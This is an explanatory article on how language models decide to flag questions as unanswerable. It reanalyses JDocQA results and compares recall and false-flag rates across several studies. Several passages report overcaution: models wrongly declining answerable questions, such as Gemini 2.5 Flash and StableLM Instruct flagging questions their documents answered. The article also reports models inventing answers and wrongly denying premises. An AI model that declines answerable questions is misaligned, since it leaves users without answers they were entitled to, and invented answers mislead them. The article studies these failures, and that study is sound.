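# Why language models differ in how often they flag a question as unanswerable, and whether pretraining explains it

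## What does it mean for a model to flag a question as unanswerable?

People often use a language model, a computer program that produces text in response to text, to answer questions about a document they supply. If the document does not contain the answer, the model should flag the question as unanswerable with a statement such as "not mentioned in the text". Models differ widely in how often they do this. The difference appears even among models of similar size that had the same further training, and Onami, Kurita and colleagues (2024) suspected in *JDocQA* that it comes from pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training.

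Take a short passage about the video game *Minecraft*:

> Horse armor comes in leather, iron, gold and diamond. Golden horse armor gives a horse 7 armor points.

The passage gives the armor points for golden horse armor, which are 7, but not for copper horse armor. The question "How many armor points does copper horse armor give?" therefore has no answer in the passage. A model that outputs "the passage does not cover copper armor" flags the question as unanswerable. A model that outputs "8" has invented an answer, which researchers call a hallucination or a confabulation.

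Real models have produced each of these. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about items that the game's makers added after the date of the wiki pages used in the test. One was copper horse armor, whose true value is 4 points. Google's Gemma 4 31B received pages on the four older kinds of armor and flagged the question. (The number in a model's name usually gives its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.) Meta's Llama 3.3 70B also flagged the question when it had the pages, but answered 8 points without them. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B answered 0 points on the grounds that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item". Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial. It resembles a flag, but it asserts that the item does not exist, which the model could not check.

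A model can also wrongly flag an answerable question. When asked which Minecraft mob (creature) frightens cave spiders, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that the context did not contain the answer, although the top passage it had received named armadillos.

### Kinds of unanswerable question

In the copper armor example, the answer is missing from a supplied text. SQuAD 2.0, an English reading test from 2018, contains many questions like this. A person can check whether such a question is unanswerable just by reading the text.

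When no text comes with the question, the model has only what it retained from training, and some questions can't be answered from that. These are harder to identify because few developers publish their training data. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, therefore used Pythia, a model whose training text is public. They searched that text for documents containing the answers to trivia questions, and classed a question as unanswerable for Pythia if they found none. An earlier method had classed a question as unanswerable unless the model answered it correctly every time. Kusuma and colleagues found the answer in the training text for 94.7% of the questions that method classed as unanswerable, so a model's failure to answer is weak evidence that the answer was missing from its training text.

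Some questions can't be answered by anyone, such as who will win a future election. A model can learn to recognize many of these from their wording and subject, without estimating its own knowledge.

Whether a question is unanswerable can depend on the instructions. Thakur and colleagues gave several models one retrieved passage per question and told them to answer only from that passage. The models flagged 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the questions that counted as answerable. When the instructions allowed them to use their own knowledge, they flagged only 5–19% of the answerable ones. More than half of the answerable questions had been written from a different passage than the one supplied, so many of the extra flags were correct under the stricter instruction. A question is therefore unanswerable if its answer is not in the text supplied or, when no text is supplied,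 if the model cannot know it.

A model abstains when it withholds an answer because necessary knowledge is missing, and flagging a question as unanswerable is one way to abstain. A safety refusal, by contrast, declines a request because it is harmful. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) leaves safety refusals out of its collection of tests for this reason, while *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" for both.

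### How a model acquires the habit

In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The version of Pythia that Kusuma and colleagues used has 12 billion parameters and was pretrained on 207 billion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but has not yet been trained to handle a question that has no answer.

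Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. For document questions, each example might include a passage, a question and a reference answer. When the passage doesn't contain the answer, the reference answer is a set phrase such as "not mentioned in the text", and training makes the model more likely to use that phrase in similar cases.

Post-training is all training after pretraining. In the typical sequence described by Kirichenko and colleagues, developers fine-tune the base model to follow instructions, then adjust it toward responses that people prefer. More recently, many have added reinforcement learning, in which a program checks outputs such as the result of a sum and correct ones are rewarded. Researchers adapting a model to their own documents can start from a base model or from one that has already been through some of these stages. Two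 models that receive identical fine-tuning may therefore have had quite different training beforehand.

### Readiness and skill

The flag rate is the share of all questions, answerable or not, that a model flags. Three other quantities determine it:

- *u*, the unanswerable share: the proportion of questions in the dataset that really have no answer;
- *r*, the recall on unanswerable questions: the proportion of those questions that the model flags;
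- *a*, the false-flag rate: the proportion of answerable questions that the model wrongly flags.

Correct flags make up *u·r* of all the questions and false flags make up (1 − *u*)·*a*, so

**flag rate = *u·r* + (1 − *u*)·*a***

Suppose that a dataset has 2,000 questions and that 15% of them are unanswerable, about the share in JDocQA. That makes 300 unanswerable questions and 1,700 answerable ones. A model with a recall of 50% and a false-flag rate of 15% flags 150 of the former and 255 of the latter, 405 in all, or about 20%. Now replace the model with a program that ignores the questions and flags 20% of them at random. It flags 60 unanswerable questions and 340 answerable ones, 400 in all, which is again 20%. Quite different behaviour can lie behind the same rate:

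| Imagined model | Recall *r* | False-flag rate *a* | Correct flags | False flags | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately skilled | 50% | 15% | 150 | 255 | 20.25% |
| Random | 20% | 20% | 60 | 340 | 20% |
| Catches everything, slightly overcautious | 100% | 5.9% | 300 | 100 | 20% |
| Flags only answerable questions | 0% | 23.5% | 0 | 400 | 20% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 300 | 0 | 15% |

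The perfect model has the lowest flag rate of the five. A flag rate measures a model's tendency to flag questions, not its ability to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It also depends on the dataset. If half the questions were unanswerable, the same moderately skilled model would have a flag rate of 32.5%.

Thakur and colleagues measured recall on 300 unanswerable questions and the share of 700 answerable questions that each model attempted. With one round of retrieved passages, Gemma 4 31B had a recall of 83.3% and a false-flag rate of 4.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 87.7% and a false-flag rate of 21.3%. By the identity, Gemma flagged about 28% of all the questions and Gemini about 41%. False flags account for nearly all of that gap, which can't be seen from the overall rates alone.

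Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people report faint signals, has separate measures for skill and readiness. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied it to models that must decide whether to act. Carried over to flagging, its formulas are

*d′* = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*a*)  and  *c* = −½[*z*(*r*) + *z*(*a*)],

where *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The sensitivity *d′* measures skill, and it is zero when a model flags both kinds of question equally often. The criterion *c* measures reluctance, so a lower value means a model readier to flag. The moderately skilled model above has a *d′* of about 1.04 and the random one has a *d′* of 0. Their criteria are about 0.52 and 0.84, which means that even as a measure of readiness the flag rate is a rough one: two models can share it and still differ somewhat in *c*.

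Conversely, models can have similar skill but opposite habits. Dong and colleagues looked at a test of when a model should call an outside tool, such as a search function. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on cases that need the tool and its accuracy on cases that don't), at 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. The test measured acting rather than flagging, but balanced accuracy is calculated the same way for both.

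Another remedy is to design the test so that a model can't score well just by abstaining readily. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks for models that operate software. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the model should proceed with one and abstain from the other, and it scores only if it handles both correctly. A model that always proceeds or always abstains scores zero. One that abstains at random with probability *p* succeeds on average on *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs, which never exceeds 25%.

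### How researchers count flags

Measuring any of these rates requires a way to recognize a flag. This is simplest when fine-tuning has taught every model the same set phrase, as in JDocQA, because a program can search the outputs for it. The count is easy to run and repeat, but it misses flags worded differently, so it would understate the rate for a model that never learned the phrase.

A looser method compares each output with a list of typical phrases. Kusuma and colleagues used 18 phrases, including "I don't know" and "It is impossible to answer". A separate program converted the output and each phrase into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and the output counted as a flag if its similarity to any phrase exceeded 0.75. Both the list and the threshold affect the measured rate of flagging. None of the 18 phrases mentions a passage or a document, so the list suits questions without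 a supplied text better than questions about one. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected the method for their own tests because flags take too many forms. For example, a model may ask for a missing detail, or answer one part of a question and explain why it cannot answer the rest.

They instead used a second language model as a judge, which receives the question and the response and outputs "yes" or "no". The judge was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had also labelled. However, it may also have been told whether the model should have abstained, because the version of its prompt that *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces includes that label. A judge with that information could lean toward the label when a response is ambiguous, which would make models look more skilled than they are.

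Judges also mistake cautious wording for abstention. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) compared an automatic detector with human annotators on 100 responses. The detector counted 43 abstentions, while the annotators, by majority vote, counted 33. It caught 30 of those 33 and wrongly flagged 13 other responses. Most of the 13 hedged heavily, and some of these discussed the lack of information at length before giving a definite answer.

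Even with an accurate judge, the ranking of models can depend on how borderline responses are counted. Thakur and colleagues' judge agreed with the human majority on 96% of 70 responses. Under their strict rule, which does not count premise denials as flags, Cohere's Command A had a recall of 69.7% and the Qwen3.5 family had 35.1%. Under a lenient rule that does count them, recall was 72.0% for Command A and 73.9% for Qwen3.5. The choice of rule also changed the measured effect of "thinking", a setting in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Without retrieved passages, thinking significantly lowered recall for 8 of 13 models under the strict rule. Under the lenient rule, it lowered recall for 3 and raised it for 5.

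## How far apart were models fine-tuned on the same Japanese documents?

JDocQA contains 11,600 Japanese-language questions about 5,504 PDF documents. Onami and colleagues collected the documents from ministries, local governments and public web archives in Japan. Most are pamphlets, slide decks and reports on subjects such as farming, schools, health and local services. Forty-three annotators wrote two to four questions and answers for each document, without using AI tools, which were not allowed. They aimed for questions that draw on both the text and something visual, such as a table or a map.

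The questions come in four types:

- 1,855 yes/no questions;
- 2,052 factoid questions, whose answer is a name or another fact from the document;
- 1,866 numerical questions, which sometimes need a small calculation;
- 5,827 open-ended questions, whose answer is a sentence or more.

Each type includes some questions that the annotators deliberately made unanswerable. The reference answer to all of these is 本文中に記載がありません ("not mentioned in the text").

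The *Dataset Card for JDocQA* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, includes one example. The document is about a planned safety manual for unloading tanker trucks at filling stations, and the page supplied with the question lists the manual's headings. One heading covers emergency measures on discovering an oil overflow, and the question asks what measures the manual requires. The page doesn't give them, so the correct response is the set phrase, even though nearly every word of the question also appears in the text.

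### Nine models, one training set

Onami and colleagues fine-tuned nine text models on these questions. Three came from the Japanese company rinna, with 336 million, 1 billion and about 4 billion parameters. The others were CyberAgent's OpenCALM-7B, the Matsuo Lab's weblab-10B, Preferred Networks' PLaMo-13B, the Base and Instruct versions of Stability AI's Japanese StableLM-Alpha-7B, and Meta's Llama-2-7B, the only one not built mainly for Japanese.

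Each model received the document's text, the question and a hint about the format, such as "please answer in Yes/No form". The hint stayed the same when the question was unanswerable, so to flag an unanswerable yes/no question, a model had to output the set phrase despite the instruction to answer yes or no.

The data was split into 9,290 questions for training, 1,134 for validation (choosing the training settings) and 1,176 for the final test. In a companion paper in Japanese, Onami and colleagues write that all questions about a given PDF are in the same part, so no model was tested on a document it was fine-tuned on.

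After fine-tuning, OpenCALM-7B flagged 11.9% of all questions and weblab-10B flagged 13.7%. Onami and colleagues report only that the other seven models flagged "around or more than 20%". Model size does not explain the gap. Four of the nine models have 7 billion parameters, and only one of them had a low flag rate. The smallest model, with 336 million parameters, flagged questions about as often as models twenty times its size, while weblab-10B, the second largest, flagged fewer.

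Two fairly large models scored badly despite having the same fine-tuning data as the others, so Onami and colleagues "suspect this is due to their pretraining". They discuss this in only one paragraph and did not test it. They did not compare the models' pretraining texts, or pretrain a model in two different ways and fine-tune both versions. Their argument holds only if no other difference between the models could have changed how often they flagged questions as unanswerable.

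### How many of the questions had no answer?

A flag rate of 11.9% is low compared with 20%, but whether it is too low depends on how many questions were actually unanswerable. Onami and colleagues report this count inconsistently. Their table of statistics lists 1,788 unanswerable questions (15.4%) and 1,000 that need more than one page, but their running text swaps the two figures, which would make the unanswerable share 8.6%. The companion paper's text also gives a share of about a tenth, although its table lists 1,788.

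The published scores can settle which is right, because Onami and colleagues scored every model twice, once on all questions and once on only the answerable ones. They did not report the number of test questions of each type, but it can be worked out from the scores. For yes/no, factoid and numerical questions, the score is the percentage of outputs that match the reference answer after some tidying of punctuation and endings, so it must correspond to a whole number of matching outputs. The yes/no scores on the full test set all fit a total of 169 questions, and those on the answerable part fit 146, which leaves 23 unanswerable yes/no questions. The same reasoning gives 215 factoid questions, 198 of them answerable, and 171 numerical questions, 152 of them answerable. In all, 59 of these 555 short-answer questions have no answer.

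That leaves 621 open-ended questions in the test set. Their score is BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many word sequences an output shares with the reference answer, so it does not correspond to a count of correct answers. But the published average for each model is weighted by the number of questions, and that is enough to find the missing number. On the answerable questions, Llama-2 got 148 of the 496 short-answer questions right, had a BLEU score of 21.87 on the open-ended ones, and averaged 25.70. If *m* is the number of answerable open-ended questions, then

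(100 × 148 + 21.87*m*) / (496 + *m*) = 25.70,

which gives *m* ≈ 536. The other models' scores give values within a few questions of this. About 85 open-ended questions are therefore unanswerable, and with the 59 short-answer ones the total is about 144 of 1,176, or 12.2%.

The same calculation for the validation set gives about 196 unanswerable questions out of 1,134, or 17.3%. Across both sets, 14.7% of questions are unanswerable, which is much closer to the table's 15.4% than 8.6% is. Part of the gap between the two sets comes from the 132 questions about websites, which are all in the test set and all answerable. Without them, the test set's share would be 13.8%. Anyone can check these shares by counting the annotations in Onami and colleagues' public online repository.

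Onami and colleagues do not say whether they measured the flag rates on the test set or the validation set. If they used the test set, a perfect model would have flagged 12.2% of the questions, so OpenCALM's 11.9% is almost exactly right, weblab's 13.7% is slightly high, and the other seven models flagged far too often. If they used the validation set, the perfect rate would be 17.3%, which makes OpenCALM and weblab too low and the other seven somewhat too high. OpenCALM and weblab therefore flagged less than the other models but not clearly less than they should have, and it is at least as natural to ask why the other seven flagged so much.

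### How many did each model catch?

The same pairs of scores also give recall on unanswerable questions, which Onami and colleagues do not report. An output on an unanswerable question counts as correct only if it matches the set phrase. So subtracting the number of correct answers on answerable questions from the number on all questions gives the number of unanswerable questions that the model flagged.

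For OpenCALM and the yes/no questions of the test set, the steps are:

1. On all 169 questions the score is 43.78%, which is 74 correct.
2. On the 146 answerable questions the score is 46.57%, which is 68 correct.
3. The difference is 6, so OpenCALM flagged 6 of the 23 unanswerable questions.

The same calculation gives 6 of 17 for the factoid questions and 4 of 19 for the numerical questions. OpenCALM's total is 16 of 59, a recall of 27%.

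The subtraction can be checked on models that should have flagged nothing. Onami and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on a version of the data without the unanswerable questions, so these models never learned the set phrase. The subtraction gives exactly zero for all nine, on every type of short-answer question. It also gives zero for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Onami and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning and which may have flagged some questions in other words.

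The table gives the results of the calculation for the nine models trained on all the data, ordered by recall on the test set.

| Model | Flag rate, as published | Yes/no (of 23) | Factoid (of 17) | Numerical (of 19) | Test total (of 59) | Validation total (of 77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM Base 7B | about 20% or more | 14 | 9 | 6 | 29 (49%) | 36 (47%) |
| StableLM Instruct 7B | about 20% or more | 12 | 10 | 7 | 29 (49%) | 40 (52%) |
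| PLaMo-13B | about 20% or more | 17 | 6 | 4 | 27 (46%) | 43 (56%) |
| rinna 4B | about 20% or more | 14 | 6 | 7 | 27 (46%) | 35 (45%) |
| Llama-2-7B | about 20% or more | 9 | 12 | 4 | 25 (42%) | 30 (39%) |
| OpenCALM-7B | 11.9% | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 (27%) | 19 (25%) |
| weblab-10B | 13.7% | 7 | 4 | 4 | 15 (25%) | 23 (30%) |
| rinna 336M | about 20% or more | 9 | 1 | 4 | 14 (24%) | 18 (23%) |
| rinna 1B | about 20% or more | 7 | 4 | 2 | 13 (22%) | 24 (31%) |

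Five models had a recall of 42% or more, and the other four had 27% or less. OpenCALM and weblab are in the lower group, so the models that flagged fewer questions did miss more of the unanswerable ones. No model caught much more than half of the unanswerable questions, even after training on well over a thousand examples of them.

But the two small rinna models are also in the lower group, and they flagged questions about as often as the models in the upper group. Their choices were only slightly better than chance. Flagging 20% of the questions at random would catch about 12 of the 59 unanswerable ones, and these two models caught 14 and 13. Random flagging at OpenCALM's rate of 11.9% would catch 7, and OpenCALM caught 16. At weblab's rate it would catch 8, and weblab caught 15. Compared with chance, OpenCALM and weblab flagged less often but picked their questions considerably better than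 the small models did.

The identity from the first section gives a rough false-flag rate for each model. These estimates assume that the published flag rates refer to the test set, that recall was the same on the open-ended questions as on the others, and that the 336M model's flag rate was exactly 20%. On those assumptions, OpenCALM flagged 27% of the unanswerable questions and about 10% of the answerable ones, a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.7. The 336M model flagged 24% and 19%, a *d′* of 0.14. The validation figures give similar results for both models. The 1B model looks nearly random on the test set but better on the validation set, where it would have flagged 31% of the unanswerable questions and 18% of the answerable ones.

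Without exact flag rates, it is harder to tell whether the models with high recall were more skilled than OpenCALM. StableLM Base, for example, had a recall of 49%. If it flagged 20% of all questions, its false-flag rate was about 16% and its *d′* about 1.0, well above OpenCALM's. If it flagged 30%, its false-flag rate was about 27% and its *d′* about 0.6, slightly below OpenCALM's. The reported flag rate, "around or more than 20%", is consistent with both. The higher recall could therefore come from more skill, more flagging, or both.

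The counts also bear on why OpenCALM and weblab scored poorly, which is what led Onami and colleagues to look at flag rates. On the 555 short-answer questions of the test set, OpenCALM got 116 right and StableLM Base got 191. Unanswerable questions account for only 13 of that 75-question gap, and answerable questions account for the other 62. Even on answerable yes/no questions, OpenCALM was right less than half the time, and a program that always output "yes" would have beaten it. Flagging too few questions explains a small part of OpenCALM's low score, and most of the rest must come from wrong answers or false flags on answerable questions.

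### How much weight the counts can bear

With only 59 questions, the 95% confidence intervals for recall are wide, at about 17% to 40% for OpenCALM and 37% to 62% for StableLM Base. The 13-question difference between them is still larger than chance would usually produce, and the validation set shows a gap of similar size. Llama-2's lead of 9 over OpenCALM could be due to chance. The order within the lower group means nothing, because the counts range only from 13 to 16 on the test set and the order changes on the validation set.

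The validation counts add 77 questions, but they are slightly weaker evidence because Onami and colleagues used that set to choose the training settings. PLaMo caught 17 of the 23 unanswerable yes/no questions but only 6 of the 17 factoid ones, while Llama-2 caught 9 and 12. These counts are too small to show whether the two models handle each type differently or the difference is noise. The short-answer questions are less than half of the unanswerable ones. Recall on the 85 open-ended questions is unknown, because an output can earn a partial BLEU score by sharing some words with the set phrase without flagging the question as unanswerable.

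Recall also varied between versions of the same language model, StableLM Instruct. Onami and colleagues fine-tuned a version that accepts images but could take in only half as much text. By the same subtraction, it flagged 36 of the 59 unanswerable questions when given a picture of the document page and 37 when given a blank white picture, while the text-only model flagged 29. (The count can't be calculated for another variant, which received cropped images, because its published scores fail the zero check.) The difference of 7 or 8 questions could be due to chance, but it is more than half the gap between OpenCALM and StableLM Base. Part of the spread among the nine models could therefore come from the set-up rather than the models themselves.

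The quality of the labels is another concern. In *JAMMEval*, Sugiura, Maeda and colleagues (2026) revised seven Japanese sets of questions about images, including JDocQA, in two rounds of human checking. They removed 26.0% of the JDocQA items they examined, the highest proportion for any of the seven sets, often because the page had little on it to ask about, as with a title page. They reworded, corrected or replaced many of the remaining items. The average accuracy of the models they tested rose from 42.5% to 68.8%.

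Not all of that rise reflects mistakes in JDocQA, because Sugiura and colleagues turned the open-ended questions into short-answer ones, which are easier to mark, and kept only the first image where a question had several. They do not report how many of the original "unanswerable" labels were wrong. If a fair number were, some of the apparent misses in the table may be correct answers to questions that the document does answer. All nine models were scored against the same labels, so label errors are a poor explanation for the spread between them, but they do make every recall figure and the unanswerable share less certain.

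Models also wrongly flagged some answerable questions. In the companion paper, Onami and colleagues print StableLM Instruct's output on a question about a car that a town was auctioning to recover unpaid taxes. The document identifies the car as a Toyota Probox that had been driven 124,344 km. StableLM Instruct flagged the question as unanswerable, while StableLM Base gave the make and mileage. StableLM Instruct correctly flagged another question, about what had affected Iran's GDP and consumer prices in 2016.

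All nine models date from 2023 or earlier, and even the best of them answered only 17% of the factoid questions and 22% of the numerical ones correctly. In *AdaDocVQA*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) reported 53% and 44% on JDocQA with a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter model that also received the page images. The comparison is loose because they recast the training questions as four-option multiple choice. They also removed the unanswerable questions from the training data, so their results do not show how often a stronger model would flag questions after the same fine-tuning as the nine.

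## Do other comparisons find the same spread among models of similar size?

Other comparisons also find large gaps between models of similar size. Some researchers give several models the same fine-tuning, as Onami and colleagues did, so differences in fine-tuning can't explain the results. Others test models as their developers released them, so the models differ in both pretraining and post-training. None of these studies changes the pretraining data alone, so none shows that the data causes the gaps.

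### The same training examples for every model

In *AGent*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned six English models on SQuAD 2.0 with identical settings. The training set has 130,319 questions, a third of them unanswerable. The models are the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, which are older than the Japanese models and mostly much smaller. They mark an answer in the passage rather than writing one, and they flag a question as unanswerable by returning nothing.

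On an unanswerable question, an empty output gets full marks and any other output gets zero, so the average score on these questions is the recall. On an answerable question, the score depends on how many words the output shares with the reference answer. A false flag scores zero, so the false-flag rate can't exceed 100% minus the average score on answerable questions.

| Model | Parameters | Recall on unanswerable questions | Score on answerable questions | Highest possible false-flag rate |
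|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | about 110 million | 70.9% | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| SpanBERT base | about 110 million | 76.8% | 85.9% | 14.1% |
| RoBERTa base | about 125 million | 82.5% | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| BERT large | about 340 million | 77.2% | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| SpanBERT large | about 340 million | 83.0% | 88.5% | 11.5% |
| RoBERTa large | about 355 million | 84.6% | 85.7% | 14.3% |

Recall differed by 12 percentage points among the base models and by 7 among the large ones. The test has 5,945 unanswerable questions, so sampling error is only about one point either way. RoBERTa base flagged more unanswerable questions than BERT large, which is nearly three times its size, and the two scored the same on answerable questions. The spread among base models was wider on unfamiliar material, with recall ranging from 53% to 79% on unanswerable Google queries from another dataset.

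This comes close to a test of pretraining as a whole, because the three families have almost the same internal design and differ mainly in how their developers pretrained them. BERT's developers trained it to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one passage followed another, using text from Wikipedia and books. RoBERTa's developers pretrained for longer and on more text, so its higher recall could come from either change. SpanBERT's developers kept BERT's text but hid runs of adjacent words and replaced the second task. SpanBERT base's recall was still 6 points higher than BERT base's, which suggests that pretraining can matter even when the text stays the same.

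BERT base did worse than RoBERTa base and SpanBERT base on both answerable and unanswerable questions, so much of its disadvantage is lower skill. The gap between RoBERTa base and SpanBERT base may owe more to how readily each model flags questions as unanswerable. RoBERTa base caught more of the unanswerable questions and scored slightly lower on the answerable ones, as expected of a model that flags more readily.

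In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used larger models: OpenLLaMA-3B and Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. In one experiment they fine-tuned all three on the same questions and correct answers, without teaching them to flag anything, then gave them only unanswerable questions, with a prompt that allowed them to decline. On 1,032 questions from the SelfAware dataset, LLaMA-7B flagged 35%, LLaMA-13B 12% and OpenLLaMA-3B 5%. LLaMA-7B also flagged the largest share of two other sets, one of questions that contradict common sense (18%, against 6% and 2%) and one of questions about invented things (21%, against 2% and 1%).

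Meta pretrained LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on the same data, so the data can't explain why one flagged nearly three times as many SelfAware questions as the other after fine-tuning. Their rates before fine-tuning didn't predict the result either. LLaMA-13B had flagged the most SelfAware questions, at 28%, and LLaMA-7B the fewest, at 17%. Model size or chance could have contributed to the difference.

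A starting number called a seed controls the random choices in fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) compared pairs of small models that differed only in their seeds on 12,148 ambiguous questions, counting how often one model did not abstain when the other did. With ordinary fine-tuning, this rate ranged from 1.7% to 22.9% across pairs. A gap of a few points between two models that were each fine-tuned once may therefore reflect the seed, although a gap like the one between the two LLaMA models is harder to explain that way.

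### The same recipe, with different labels

Researchers who train a model to flag questions it can't answer usually create the training labels separately for each model. They first ask the model the questions without a supplied text. If it answers a question correctly, they keep the correct answer as the label, and if not, they use a phrase such as "I don't know" instead. An "unanswerable" question in these studies is therefore one that the model failed to answer, so a weaker model gets more examples of flagging.

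For this setting, *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) defines rough equivalents of recall and the false-flag rate, called the prudence score and the over-conservativeness score.

*R-Tuning* shows how strongly the labels can affect the flag rate. On multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, the original OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B models were right 21%, 27% and 41% of the time. The labels made for each model also differed, and after training on them, the models flagged 94%, 90% and 57% of the test questions. On simple factual questions, such as which country a politician is a citizen of, the models' original accuracy was more similar, at 36% to 42%. Their labels were also similar, and all three flagged 55% or 56% after training.

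In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the chat versions of Meta's Llama-2 on questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection. They labelled a question as known only if all ten of a model's sampled answers were correct. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the model, they then fine-tuned fresh copies of the 7-billion-parameter model with labels made for two other models of the same size, Mistral-7B and Baichuan2-7B. They report the four possible outcomes as shares of all 11,313 test questions, and the rates in the table are calculated from those shares.

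| Model fine-tuned | Source of the labels | Flag rate | Recall on unanswerable questions | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B | 65.4% | 84.1% | 42.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-13B | 58.9% | not calculated | not calculated |
| Llama-2-70B | Llama-2-70B | 33.5% | not calculated | not calculated |
| Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | 78.3% | 92.2% | 61.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Baichuan2-7B | 89.4% | 96.6% | 80.7% |

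(Recall for the two larger models would require their exact unanswerable shares, which Cheng and colleagues show only in a chart. The last two rows assume that the test labels stayed those of Llama-2-7B.)

The 70-billion-parameter model flagged half as many questions as the 7-billion one, but it could answer more questions correctly, so its training data contained fewer flags. The procedure also differed slightly. Cheng and colleagues kept the version of each smaller model that did best on the validation set, but they kept the last version of the largest model because the one with the lowest validation error wrongly flagged many questions it could answer.

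Changing the labels raised Llama-2-7B's flag rate from 65% to 89%, with the same pretraining and questions. Most of the increase came from the model's greater readiness to flag questions. With Baichuan2's labels, its sensitivity (*d′*) fell only from about 1.2 to 1.0, while its criterion (*c*) dropped from −0.4 to −1.3. A study that gives each model its own labels can therefore produce different flag rates even if the models would respond to training in the same way.

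A more recent comparison found a gap between models that the number of "I don't know" labels doesn't explain. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) applied the R-Tuning recipe to Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and averaged the results over three seeds. Both models were tested on three sets of unanswerable questions, including ALCUNA, which asks about invented entities. Llama flagged 98% of the ALCUNA questions and Qwen 78%. Llama flagged 92% and Qwen 68% on the second set, and 98% and 83% on the third.

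Before fine-tuning, Qwen answered 55% of the training questions correctly and Llama 66%, so Qwen should have received more "I don't know" labels and learned to flag more questions. After fine-tuning, it flagged fewer than Llama. When An and colleagues only prompted the original models to admit ignorance, Qwen flagged 86% of the ALCUNA questions and Llama 78%. Fine-tuning therefore reversed the order, as it had for the LLaMA models in *R-Tuning*.

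The size of the gap also depends on the training method. An and colleagues took the labels from a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. One version of their method left Llama at 99.7% on ALCUNA and Qwen at 69.7%, a gap of 30 points. Another version, which also dropped the training questions on which the classifier was least certain, brought the two models to 98.2% and 94.5%, a gap of about 4 points.

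Those three test sets contain no answerable questions, so they can't show whether Llama was more skilled or only readier to flag. Llama's high recall on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions, isn't evidence of skill either. An and colleagues publish a combined score for flagging there, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct). Llama's score of 96.1 means its recall was at least 92%, while Qwen's 63.6 implies a recall of a little under half. But Llama originally answered only about 7% of the questions correctly, so a program that flagged every question would have scored 96.5.

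### Models as released

Comparisons of released models cover many more systems and show what users would encounter. But they can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, because each developer made its own choices in both.

Kirichenko and colleagues built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17, then made three more by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question. The benchmark covers questions with no known answer, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. One question with missing context, about how much of a drug to give a dog, states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

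Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including versions of the same model from different stages of training. Recall varied greatly by dataset, from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, but no model led on every dataset. Size made almost no difference to average recall among Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which range from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, though gains on some datasets could have cancelled losses on others.

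More accurate models didn't reliably have higher recall either. Models that solved more of the school mathematics problems tended to abstain more often when a problem lacked necessary information, but on questions about recent events, the more accurate models tended to abstain less.

The same separation appears among much smaller models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which all answered 30% to 32% of its questions correctly. Llama did not correctly answer 487 of the questions about events after its training data ended, and it declined to answer 475 of those (97.5%) rather than giving a wrong answer. The other two models behaved differently on this type of question despite their similar accuracy.

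For *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur and colleagues let the models search 2,642 pages of the Minecraft wiki as they stood on March 31, 2025, and drew the unanswerable questions from 170 pages created later. One language model wrote the questions, another checked them against the older pages, and the researchers then reviewed all the unanswerable ones by hand.

To check for leaks, they also asked the models these questions without any pages. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, even though its training data ended before the new pages appeared, so its correct answers were probably guesses based on older game rules. No model with an unknown training date scored higher.

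Larger models answered more accurately but did not flag unanswerable questions more reliably. Across 20 models with public parameters, the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.60 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association). The correlation between size and recall on unanswerable questions was −0.24, not statistically significant. Release date also had no significant association with recall across all 27 models (−0.16). A sample of 20 or 27 models could miss a modest effect but would probably have shown a strong upward trend.

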